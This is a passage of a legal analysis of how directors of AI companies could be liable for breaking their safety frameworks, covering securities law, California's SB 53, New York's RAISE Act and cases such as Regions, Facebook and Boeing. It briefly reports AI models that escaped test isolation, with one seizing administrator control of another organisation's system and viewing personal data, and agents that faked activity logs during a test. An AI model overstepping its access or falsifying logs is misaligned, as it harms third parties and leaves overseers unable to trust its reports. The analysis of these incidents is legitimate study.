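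Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but kept the fraud claims about the Security Statement. He found that the SEC had adequately alleged that the statement was false about passwords and access controls. SolarWinds had written it for customers, but he held that it could still mislead investors because they could read it on the company's public website. He dismissed the claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which the company had praised its commitment to security, because he considered that praise puffery.

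This reasoning would undermine an AI company's argument that its safety framework is only a technical document for researchers. Google DeepMind's statement about assessing new models is at least as specific as SolarWinds' claim about passwords. OpenAI's statement about "sufficiently" reducing risks before release is less specific, and investors would have to prove that OpenAI did not believe its safeguards were sufficient.

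Engelmayer ruled on the SEC's allegations, and no trial tested them. The SEC dropped the case on 20 November 2025 and cannot bring it again. It said the decision to drop the case did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, so other judges can disagree with it.

Private investors had already sued over the Security Statement in Texas, where a judge let their case continue in 2022. SolarWinds agreed to pay $26 million to settle it. Unlike the shareholders who lost the derivative suit in Delaware, the Texas investors did not need to point to a positive law on cybersecurity, because they sued over what SolarWinds had told them.

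The SEC has not yet brought a prominent case over an AI company's safety framework. Its AI cases have mostly concerned "AI washing", or exaggerating how a company uses AI or what its AI can do. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 over such claims. In 2025 it sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, who had raised more than $42 million from private investors. He allegedly told them that AI completed customers' purchases when contract workers were doing it by hand. The same law would apply to a lie about safety testing, but it is easier to prove that a product does not work as advertised than that a safeguard was inadequate.

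### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering on 18 November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion. Its registration statement took effect the same day, so under section 11 a court would compare the prospectus with the facts on 18 November, not with what Anthropic learned or did later.

Anthropic describes its legal structure as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility" on the prospectus cover in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That phrase is probably puffery. But Anthropic also states that its Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally choose a majority of the directors, which investors can check against its charter.

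Anthropic's original filing of 26 October devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, the section where companies warn investors what could go wrong (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), an analysis of the filing by the Chinese business site Huxiu, counted nine risk factors about safety and noted that Anthropic cited its Responsible Scaling Policy and Frontier Safety Roadmap as part of its response.

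By citing the policy in its prospectus, Anthropic gave investors a way to sue under section 11 if it breached the policy. A false statement that appears only on the company's website is not part of the registration statement unless the company formally incorporates it. But if Anthropic told investors that it was using the policy to manage these risks when it had already stopped following an important part of the policy, they could argue that the prospectus itself was misleading.

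Anthropic also disclosed past safety incidents. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) describes four models that reached real computer systems during tests that should have been isolated, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error during testing with an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. An early version of one model found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed someone's personal data. Anthropic told investors that it had notified everyone affected and had found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other.

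These disclosures reduce Anthropic's exposure, since investors cannot easily complain that it hid something its prospectus disclosed. But the disclosures must also be accurate. If an internal investigator had found signs that a model was evading oversight, for example, the claim to have found no such evidence would be false, and directors would have to prove that they had checked the claim reasonably.

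According to Almazora, the filing also disclosed that in October the FTC had sent Anthropic a compulsory request for information on consumer protection, product safety and other subjects. Anthropic had also delayed training its next frontier model for more than a month while it improved its protections against theft, and it warned that similar pauses could delay revenue and help competitors. That warning makes it harder for Anthropic to argue later that its safety practices do not matter to investors.

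The warning about pauses also protects Anthropic from investors who might object to its being too careful. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, argues that the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If Anthropic later halted a profitable model, investors could complain that it had not made that willingness clear. Securities law requires a company only to be accurate about how safe it is and what it will give up to be safer. Mowshowitz's criticism would be difficult to turn into a lawsuit, however, because the company already warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and a court would not require more vivid wording.

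Investors might have a stronger claim if it concerned who can stop a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should test whether the power to pause a release, which Anthropic describes in its filing, would hold after a missed revenue target. If executives had already been overruling the people who supposedly held that power, the description would have been misleading. A decision to overrule them next year would not make the original description misleading, although Anthropic would then have to be careful about repeating it.

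### Risks that have already happened

A company can mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has. In March 2018 Google discovered that a software flaw had exposed private data from its social network, Google+, for about three years. Staff warned executives in a memo that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2021 that investors could sue over those reports, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

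Two years later the same court allowed a similar claim against Facebook, which had warned that people might misuse its users' data when it allegedly knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica already had. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. Other courts have been more forgiving. In the SolarWinds case, Engelmayer dismissed the SEC's claim that the company should have updated its risk factors after two customers reported suspicious activity, because SolarWinds had not yet connected the incidents to a wider attack.

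Anthropic changed one of its risk factors in this way as it prepared to sell shares. Zinner found that on 26 October the company warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration in its AI development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic also warned in that amendment that it "may imminently meet" one of its policy's thresholds for AI-accelerated research. According to Zinner, when Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, it also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

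The changes came before the registration statement took effect, so investors who bought in the offering cannot sue under section 11 merely because an earlier draft was out of date. If Anthropic had left the October wording in place, those investors would have had a much better argument. They would still have needed to show a loss, which might have been difficult because news that a company's research is speeding up could raise its share price, unless investors expected the extra safety measures to cost more than the faster progress was worth.

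The same principle applies to promises. Companies often warn investors that they may fail to meet their public commitments. This warning helps if the company later breaks its safety framework, but it offers little protection if the directors already know about a serious breach when they approve it.

### Forecasts, and OpenAI's position

In 1995 Congress gave listed companies some protection from private lawsuits over forecasts and other forward-looking statements. A company is not liable if it accompanied the forecast with meaningful warnings, or if the investor cannot prove that the company knew the forecast was false. The statute excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so it does not protect the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus, but it can protect those in Anthropic's later reports as a listed company. It never protects a false statement about what a company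 already does, such as which models it monitors.

Anthropic is not liable just because a forecast in its prospectus proves wrong. Under a judge-made doctrine, specific warnings can protect a company from liability for a forecast. In its 2015 Omnicare decision, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not violate section 11 merely because it is mistaken. The opinion can still be misleading if the company leaves out facts that undercut the basis an investor would expect it to have.

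Anthropic's determination about its research threshold is partly an opinion of this kind. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. To support a claim, investors would need to show more than this omission, such as that Anthropic's own forecasts contradicted the determination and that the directors had not taken reasonable care to find out.

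OpenAI had lawyers working on an offering by September 2026, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, but it appears not to have published a registration statement yet. Its directors therefore face no section 11 claim over a share offering for now, whatever the company wrote in its Preparedness Framework. Private investors can still sue under Rule 10b-5. If OpenAI goes public, it will have to decide how to describe the Hugging Face break-in and the lawsuits against OpenAI, and its directors will have to check that description.

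### From a securities suit to an oversight claim

If a company pays investors to settle a securities suit, another shareholder may file a derivative suit to recover the money from the directors. Winning the securities suit would not be enough to win the oversight claim, which requires bad faith. Directors can be liable under section 11 for checking a prospectus carelessly, even if they did not act in bad faith. A fraud judgment under Rule 10b-5 would require intent or severe recklessness, but it might rest on what a chief executive or head of security knew, without showing that the board knew it too.

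The securities suit could still give the shareholder useful evidence. To prove due diligence, directors have to explain what they asked about safety before the offering and what answers they received, which could include warnings they later ignored. A director's signature on the registration statement is weaker evidence, because directors commonly authorise someone else to sign amendments and may not have read every change.

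## What changes when a statute or settlement makes a company follow its own framework?

If a statute requires a company to follow its own safety framework, breaching the framework violates the law. The company still writes the rules, but the state can punish it for departing from them, even if the departure misled nobody. A shareholder no longer has to explain why directors should treat a voluntary policy as binding. California has had a law like this since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws let companies promise very little, and they may cover only one of a company's several safety documents.

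### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), places its main duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

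A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage.

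SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the company's internal use of its models. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The law doesn't set any thresholds or specify when a company must stop. The office of Senator Wiener, who sponsored the bill, said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" to safety testing and security. That is only loosely true, because the law holds a company to whatever its framework currently contains.

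Under SB 53, a company that breaks its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages that risk, and whether a large developer is complying with its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt from this ban, but the duty to comply has no such exception, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework can still be liable.

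SB 53's whistleblower rule may be its most useful part for an oversight claim. A large developer must give employees who work on serious safety risks a way to report violations of the Act anonymously. At least once a quarter, it must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. Breaking the framework violates the Act, so an employee's report of a framework breach has to reach the board. Directors would need a good explanation if the reports never arrived, because the statute requires large AI developers to pass them up, whereas Blue Bell had no rule requiring managers to pass safety reports to the directors.

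The penalty is small for a company with billions in revenue, and executives might think it worth paying to release a model a month early. Directors cannot lawfully reason that way, so minutes showing that they compared the penalty with the expected revenue would be excellent evidence for a Massey claim. The shareholder might not recover much, however, because the company's losses might be little more than the penalty and legal fees unless the breach also led to an accident, other lawsuits or lost customers.

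Private plaintiffs may be able to sue over violations of SB 53 under the "unlawful" branch of California's Unfair Competition Law. In 2013 the state's Supreme Court allowed such a claim even though the statute allegedly violated gave private plaintiffs no right to sue. A company would argue that the legislature reserved SB 53's penalties for the attorney general. But private plaintiffs would be asking for an injunction or restitution, and SB 53 provides that its duties do not limit remedies under existing law.

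### What SB 53 leaves out

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Most kinds of incident that qualify involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the Hugging Face break-in does not seem to have caused any of these. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring also qualifies, even if no one is injured, when the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

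That description might fit the break-in. Mission Local reported METR's finding that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs during a cybersecurity test, which was presumably not designed to make them deceive OpenAI. The state would still have to prove the increase in catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 53, told Mission Local he believed his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

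OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It later backed four more California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. California bills normally take effect in the January after they pass, so a change made in the 2026 session would not usually apply to conduct this year.

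Even if the break-in was not a reportable incident, OpenAI could have violated SB 53 by failing to monitor its models as its framework required. The caption of the California Attorney General's November complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state could still raise SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" business practices.

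### New York, and the threat of federal preemption

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose a similar duty. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. From January 2027, it will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to Davis Polk's summary.

Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought it closer to California's law by adopting the same $500 million revenue threshold and cutting the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

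The higher penalty for repeat violations matters to directors mainly because a board whose company has already paid one penalty would find it very hard to say that it did not know the framework was binding. New York has also given a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. If those rules specify what a framework must contain, companies will have less freedom to write a vague one.

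Congress could override both laws, but it has not done so. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override state AI laws, such as Colorado's, where the two conflict. Neither action repeals a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year was a statute.

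The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered their draft in June. The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which could remove much of SB 53. But on 19 November Trahan called for a version that would leave more protective state laws in place, and Democrats will control the House from January. SB 53 applies in the meantime, so directors who ignored it because they expected Congress to override it would be taking a considerable risk.

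### Which document is binding?

SB 53 penalises a company that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". The statute defines a framework broadly, as documented technical and organisational protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy could easily meet that definition. But Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and addresses its SB 53 duties in separate compliance frameworks, including the Frontier Compliance Framework it published in December 2025.

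The attorney general could argue that the label makes no difference, because both documents set out how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic would reply that the law requires it to publish *a* framework on ten subjects, and that it has identified that document. Anthropic's reading seems better, because under the attorney general's, each extra promise would create a new way to be fined, which would give companies a reason to publish fewer of them. But the point is unsettled. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, another version of their study of twelve companies, considered it "legally unclear" what counts as a violation. They also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and such wording is hard to violate in either document.

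SB 53 still partly covers a voluntary policy kept separate from the official framework, because its ban on false statements applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic's voluntary policy described a safeguard that the company was not using, the attorney general could sue over the description without showing that the policy was Anthropic's official framework. Anthropic could escape liability only if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

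A company could sincerely make a promise in its voluntary policy and later break it without breaching its compliance framework. Suppose Anthropic is well ahead of its competitors, a situation its voluntary policy anticipates, and continues developing a dangerous model without the delay it promised. If Anthropic meant the promise when it made it, the promise was not a false statement. If the compliance framework contains no equivalent promise, Anthropic has not breached that either. Directors who knew about the decision would have allowed a breach of the voluntary policy, but not necessarily a violation of SB 53.

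They could stay in that position for long only by keeping quiet. If Anthropic told anyone it was still following the policy, it would be making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Directors who knew about the breach and read such a statement before publication would struggle to claim that the statement was reasonable.

If Anthropic promises only in its voluntary policy to notify directors promptly of a serious breach, a manager who waits two months to tell them breaks the policy but not SB 53, which requires the company to share employees' reports with directors only once a quarter.

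### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute over SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company’s Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards at that level in case a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

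OpenAI answered that it needed these safeguards only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It does not seem to have argued that the Preparedness Framework was merely voluntary. OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until May, so the same dispute today might begin with an argument about which document applied.

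The two sides also disagreed about the model's autonomy. OpenAI said that its tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But it conceded that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on tests it considered reasonable proxies. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected the claim that the wording was unclear and suggested that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

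OpenAI could lose this argument even if it had acted honestly. If a judge decided that the framework plainly required the safeguards, the company's sincere belief in another reading would not be a defence to the charge of non-compliance. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to serve its purposes, which might favour the stricter reading. OpenAI's good faith would help it much more against a charge that it had made a false statement about its compliance.

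An honest mistake of this kind would almost certainly defeat an oversight claim against the directors. Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's officers and experts. If the Safety Advisory Group told OpenAI's directors that the framework did not require the extra safeguards, and the directors had no reason to doubt it, they did not know about a breach even if one occurred.

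The defence would be much weaker if the company's staff had not believed the interpretation themselves. If a memo had warned that the framework required the safeguards, and a new interpretation then appeared just before launch, that would suggest managers had chosen it to avoid them. OpenAI published its interpretation in the safety report released with the model, which is better than inventing one after a complaint. A shareholder would want to know when the interpretation first appeared in OpenAI's internal documents, and whether the board saw any disagreement about it.

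The defence also weakens with time. OpenAI's directors have had since February to learn that outsiders read the sentence differently, and the company appears not to have replaced the framework. Leaving an unclear rule in place is probably only careless. But if the directors knew that staff had used the ambiguity to skip safeguards on a more dangerous model, they could not plausibly call it a new and surprising problem of interpretation.

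The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Its later suit against OpenAI concerns the Hugging Face break-in.

### The European code of practice

The European Union gives company frameworks legal weight less directly. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. In a letter to California that August, OpenAI (2025) said it was the first American AI company to announce that it would sign, and asked the state not to duplicate the code's requirements.

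A signatory to the code agrees to write a safety and security framework, carry out the measures in it, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. At least once a year, it must review whether it has followed the framework, including any instances in which it did not and why. That review would be very useful to a shareholder suing the directors, since it would amount to the company's own list of its framework breaches. The code also expects companies to assign oversight of systemic risk to a board committee or a suitable independent body, so at many companies some directors ought to see the review.

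The binding duties are in the AI Act, and a company may show that it met them by other means, so breaking the code is not automatically illegal. In Delaware, the code alone would look much like the guidance that failed to help SolarWinds' shareholders. A breach of the Act is more serious. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Alphabet's revenue, a fine could exceed $12 billion. A Delaware judge would probably treat the Act as positive law even though it is foreign, and a fine that large would give shareholders a loss to recover.

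### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's directors also face conditions that apply to no other AI company. OpenAI began as a charity, so when it reorganised its business in 2025 it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. In a letter that September, quoted by MLex, they told its board that safe deployment "will be required and enforced by our respective offices". In October Delaware issued a statement of no objection and California signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, both subject to conditions.

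The non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.

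These conditions mostly determine who makes OpenAI's safety decisions and on what grounds, and they do not require the company to follow its Preparedness Framework word for word. But restricting the grounds removes the justification directors would normally give for breaching a framework, that a competitor was about to overtake them. If OpenAI's directors gave that reason for skipping a safeguard, they would be admitting that they had considered something they were required to ignore.

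The conditions may also supply a "known duty to act", which a shareholder needs if the company has not broken any statute. OpenAI's directors could hardly claim ignorance of a rule that two attorneys general had negotiated with their company. They could still argue that releasing the model served the mission, for example because a more careless developer would otherwise have released one first. A judge would struggle to reject this argument without evidence that money was the real reason.

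It is uncertain how far a shareholder could rely on conditions meant to protect a charitable mission. The Foundation has no shareholders, so a committee member who failed in their duties there would answer mainly to the attorneys general. A shareholder in the for-profit company would have to sue over the conduct of that company's directors, although the two boards had nearly all the same members when the new structure began.

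Neither the statement nor the memorandum is a court order, so breaking one would not by itself put OpenAI in contempt of court. If OpenAI settled California's current suit by accepting a consent order that required it to monitor every experimental model, a judge could enforce that requirement directly. Directors who then learned that a model was running unmonitored would know that the company was disobeying a court order, whatever its safety framework required.

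## Have directors been held to answer for broken promises and ignored warnings?

Directors have had to answer for ignoring warnings, mostly when their company was already breaking a law or a regulator's order. Suits against the boards of Boeing and Facebook ended in settlements of $237.5 million and $190 million, and in 2025 a judge let a similar suit go ahead against directors of Regions Bank. But none of these cases appears to have produced a judgment against the directors after a trial, and none was based on a broken promise alone.

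### Regions Bank and the lawyer's warning

Regions, a bank with about 1,700 branches, charged some customers overdraft fees on purchases their accounts could cover when the bank approved them. Customers owed the fee if other transactions used up the money before the bank processed the purchase. The bank did this from August 2018 to July 2021. In September 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, found that the practice was illegal. Regions denied the findings but accepted a consent order and paid $191 million, of which $50 million was a penalty and about $141 million was for customers.

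A shareholder sued to recover the $191 million from the directors. Kathaleen McCormick, who heads the Court of Chancery, refused to dismiss the claims against thirteen of them. Her opinion in *Brewer v. Turner* (McCormick, 2025) relies mainly on a draft complaint that the bank's former deputy general counsel, Jeffrey Lee, had sent in November 2019. Lee said Regions had fired him for objecting to the fees. He explained which fees were illegal and why, and said he had been trying since March to persuade the bank to stop charging them. He also alleged that executives were keeping the fees until they found a way to replace the revenue. Regions settled with Lee that month, hired a law firm to review the fees, and went on charging them for another twenty months.

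McCormick considered several other possible red flags and found them too weak on their own. During the pandemic, senators had written to Regions and other banks asking them on humanitarian grounds to stop charging overdraft fees, without accusing them of wrongdoing. The CFPB had penalised another bank, USAA, but mostly for different violations. The directors had discussed a 2018 Federal Reserve bulletin that covered the practice, but McCormick doubted that it was enough by itself. Lee's complaint was much stronger because identifying legal risks had been his job.

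Weinstein, Richter and Ranga write in *Caremark Claim Survives Board’s Delay in Ending Illegal Practices* that courts have often declined to treat a whistleblower's complaint as a red flag, because an accusation does not show that the company did anything wrong. The Regions directors had reasons to doubt Lee. The chief executive considered him a troublemaker, and his complaint also accused the bank of discriminating against him by promoting a woman instead. McCormick said these points might defeat the claim at trial, but not before then.

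If a researcher resigned from an AI company and wrote to the board that the company's culture had become reckless, the directors could probably treat the letter as one person's opinion. They would find it much harder to dismiss a memo from the company's lawyer identifying a test that staff had skipped and the statute that required it. Marriott's directors escaped liability partly because nobody had told them that the company's security fell short of the FTC Act. The Regions board, by contrast, had received Lee's complaint that the fees violated Section 5 of the same Act.

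### When delay becomes bad faith

The Regions directors argued that they had responded to the problem, but more slowly than the shareholder wanted. Two board committees had decided to change the bank's method a month before Lee's complaint arrived. In December 2019 the board heard that the change would take another 14 to 18 months.

McCormick was unpersuaded. "Everyone knows that delay can be intentional," she wrote. The CFPB had found that Regions could have stopped charging the fees sooner but kept charging them while it looked for replacement revenue. She held that a board's conscious delay in correcting a practice it knows is illegal supports an inference of bad faith. Hiring a law firm did not change this, because Regions had redacted the substance of the firm's advice from the records it gave the shareholder, and McCormick could not tell whether the directors had followed it.

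This seems to conflict with the Marriott ruling, which excused directors whose repairs were probably too slow. McCormick distinguished that case in a footnote because it involved non-binding industry standards and because Marriott's board had acted as soon as it learned of the weaknesses. Both differences matter for a framework breach. Suppose an AI company's board learns in June that a safeguard is missing and approves a plan to restore it in December. If engineers need six months to rebuild it, the directors have a good defence. If engineers could restore it in a week, and the board is waiting only to protect a profitable launch, the delay looks like the one at Regions. But the comparison with Regions holds only if the law requires the safeguard. If only the company's framework requires it, the directors have postponed compliance with their own policy, and a judge may well regard the delay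 as a business decision.

The shareholder also claimed that Regions had no adequate system for monitoring the fees. McCormick quickly rejected this, saying there was "no straight-faced argument" for it. The board had a risk committee and an audit committee that both discussed overdraft rules, and a working group reported on the planned changes. The monitoring claim failed because of these arrangements, but their records helped to show what the directors had known.

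The directors asked for permission to appeal before trial. McCormick refused in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Denying Application to Certify Interlocutory Appeal*, issued on 30 October 2025, and stressed how unusual the facts were. After a multi-year investigation, a regulator had found that the company deliberately delayed to keep making money from an illegal practice. She also calculated that the court had dismissed nearly 80% of oversight claims in derivative suits since the Blue Bell decision, so she did not expect her ruling to encourage many successful ones.

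In *Turner v. Brewer* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court agreed on 15 December that the case did not justify an early appeal. The order is procedural and does not endorse McCormick's view of bad faith. Neither court has decided the shareholder's Massey claim.

The CFPB's finding would be hard to replace in a suit against an AI company. Lee had alleged the same motive, but a judge might have given his claim less weight if a regulator had not later reached the same conclusion. A shareholder who sued over a framework breach before any regulator had investigated it would need internal documents showing why the board had waited.

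### Facebook's promises become an order

The Facebook case began with the FTC's 2011 allegation that Facebook had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowed others to see it. Facebook settled without paying a fine. The resulting consent order, which became final in 2012, barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' permission before sharing their data more widely than their settings allowed.

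In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. The FTC concluded that Facebook had violated the 2012 order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty. Shareholders sued Mark Zuckerberg and other directors to recover the penalty and the company's legal costs, as Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors’ Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025) recounts.

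The first significant ruling came in May 2019, before the FTC announced the penalty, on shareholders' request to inspect Facebook's records. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Facebook, Inc. Section 220 Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights wrote that the order had put Facebook under a "positive obligation" to take specific steps on privacy. He also observed that Delaware courts look more favourably on claims about legal compliance than on claims about business risk. He granted the shareholders access but did not decide whether their claim against the directors had merit. A shareholder needs only some evidence of possible wrongdoing to inspect records, which Slights called the lowest burden of proof in Delaware law.

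A commentary on that ruling, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Caremark Claim for Positive Violation of Law* (2019), concluded that violating a consent decree strengthens an oversight claim in the same way as violating a statute. In May 2023, Laster, who later ruled in the Fox case, refused to dismiss claims of this kind against Facebook's directors. Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Must Face Privacy Suit Over Cambridge Analytica* (2023) described the case as one about repeatedly violated promises to users, but Laster said the complaint described directors who were "on notice of the law breaking" and either went along with it or consciously disregarded it (News4Jax's *Delaware judge refuses to dismiss Facebook shareholder suit over user data privacy* (2023)). He was ruling from the bench, and only on the shareholders' allegations.

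He also emphasised how much lawbreaking they alleged, saying that it was not "isolated lawbreaking" and that the violations were not immaterial. A shareholder in an AI company that missed one deadline in a consent order would have much less to allege.

The trial opened on 16 July 2025, and the parties announced a settlement the next day. Zuckerberg never testified. Tom Hals reported for Reuters that the company, by then called Meta, would receive $190 million and that its board had agreed to change its policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblower protection. McCormick's court had approved the deal by April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026).

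The $190 million settlement is large for a suit of this kind but less than 4% of the FTC penalty. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reported that the shareholders had originally sought at least $7 billion and that insurers are paying under the deal. It is unclear how much of the money relates to failed oversight, because the shareholders had also accused the board of agreeing to the FTC settlement on bad terms to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. That accusation concerned a conflict of interest and would not usually arise from a breach of a safety framework.

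### Would the Facebook claim have stood on the promises alone?

Without the 2012 order, the shareholders' claim would probably have been much weaker, though perhaps not hopeless. Facebook's broken promises to users could still have been deceptive under Section 5, but the shareholders would have had to show that the directors knew about the deception. The order made that easier to show because the FTC had already accused Facebook of misleading users about privacy and told it what to do in future. A director who then learned that the company was sharing data without permission would almost certainly have understood the legal significance.

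The order also accounts for most of the $7 billion claim. The FTC generally cannot fine a first violation, so Facebook paid nothing in 2012. If the Cambridge Analytica scandal had been its first violation, the company would not have faced a $5 billion penalty. It would still have had legal fees to recover, along with the $100 million it paid the SEC in 2019 to settle charges over its warnings to investors about the misuse of data, but the claim would have been much smaller.

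An AI company that has broken a safety promise but is not yet under an order is in roughly the position Facebook was in before its first settlement. A regulator might obtain an order without a fine, and the directors might face no consequences. Their risk would be much greater if the company broke its promises again while under that order.

### Boeing without a safety committee

The Boeing rulings are the best evidence of how much a board's own conduct matters, because the same judge reached opposite results in two suits over the safety of the same family of aircraft.

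Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Morgan Zurn, then a vice chancellor, ruled in September 2021 that shareholders could sue the directors. They had adequately alleged both that the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the first crash and that it ignored red flags between the two, as The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) explains. Boeing's audit committee was responsible for overseeing risk, but Zurn observed that "safety does not appear in its charter" and that it mostly monitored financial risks, in a passage quoted by TRENDS MENA. The shareholders also alleged that the board had put rapid production and profit ahead of engineering and safety, according to JD Supra's *Boeing’s Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*.

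The Boeing ruling may be the most useful one for a shareholder who cannot identify a broken law. Zurn's main concern was that the directors had set up no way to learn whether the company's aircraft were safe, and then did too little when one crashed. Their failure did not depend on knowing that Boeing had violated a particular regulation. But a later judge could read the ruling more narrowly, because regulators must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, while AI developers do not need a comparable certificate.

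The parties settled two months later. Boeing received $237.5 million, and its board agreed to create an independent committee on aerospace safety, appoint at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separate the jobs of chair and chief executive.

### Boeing after its reforms

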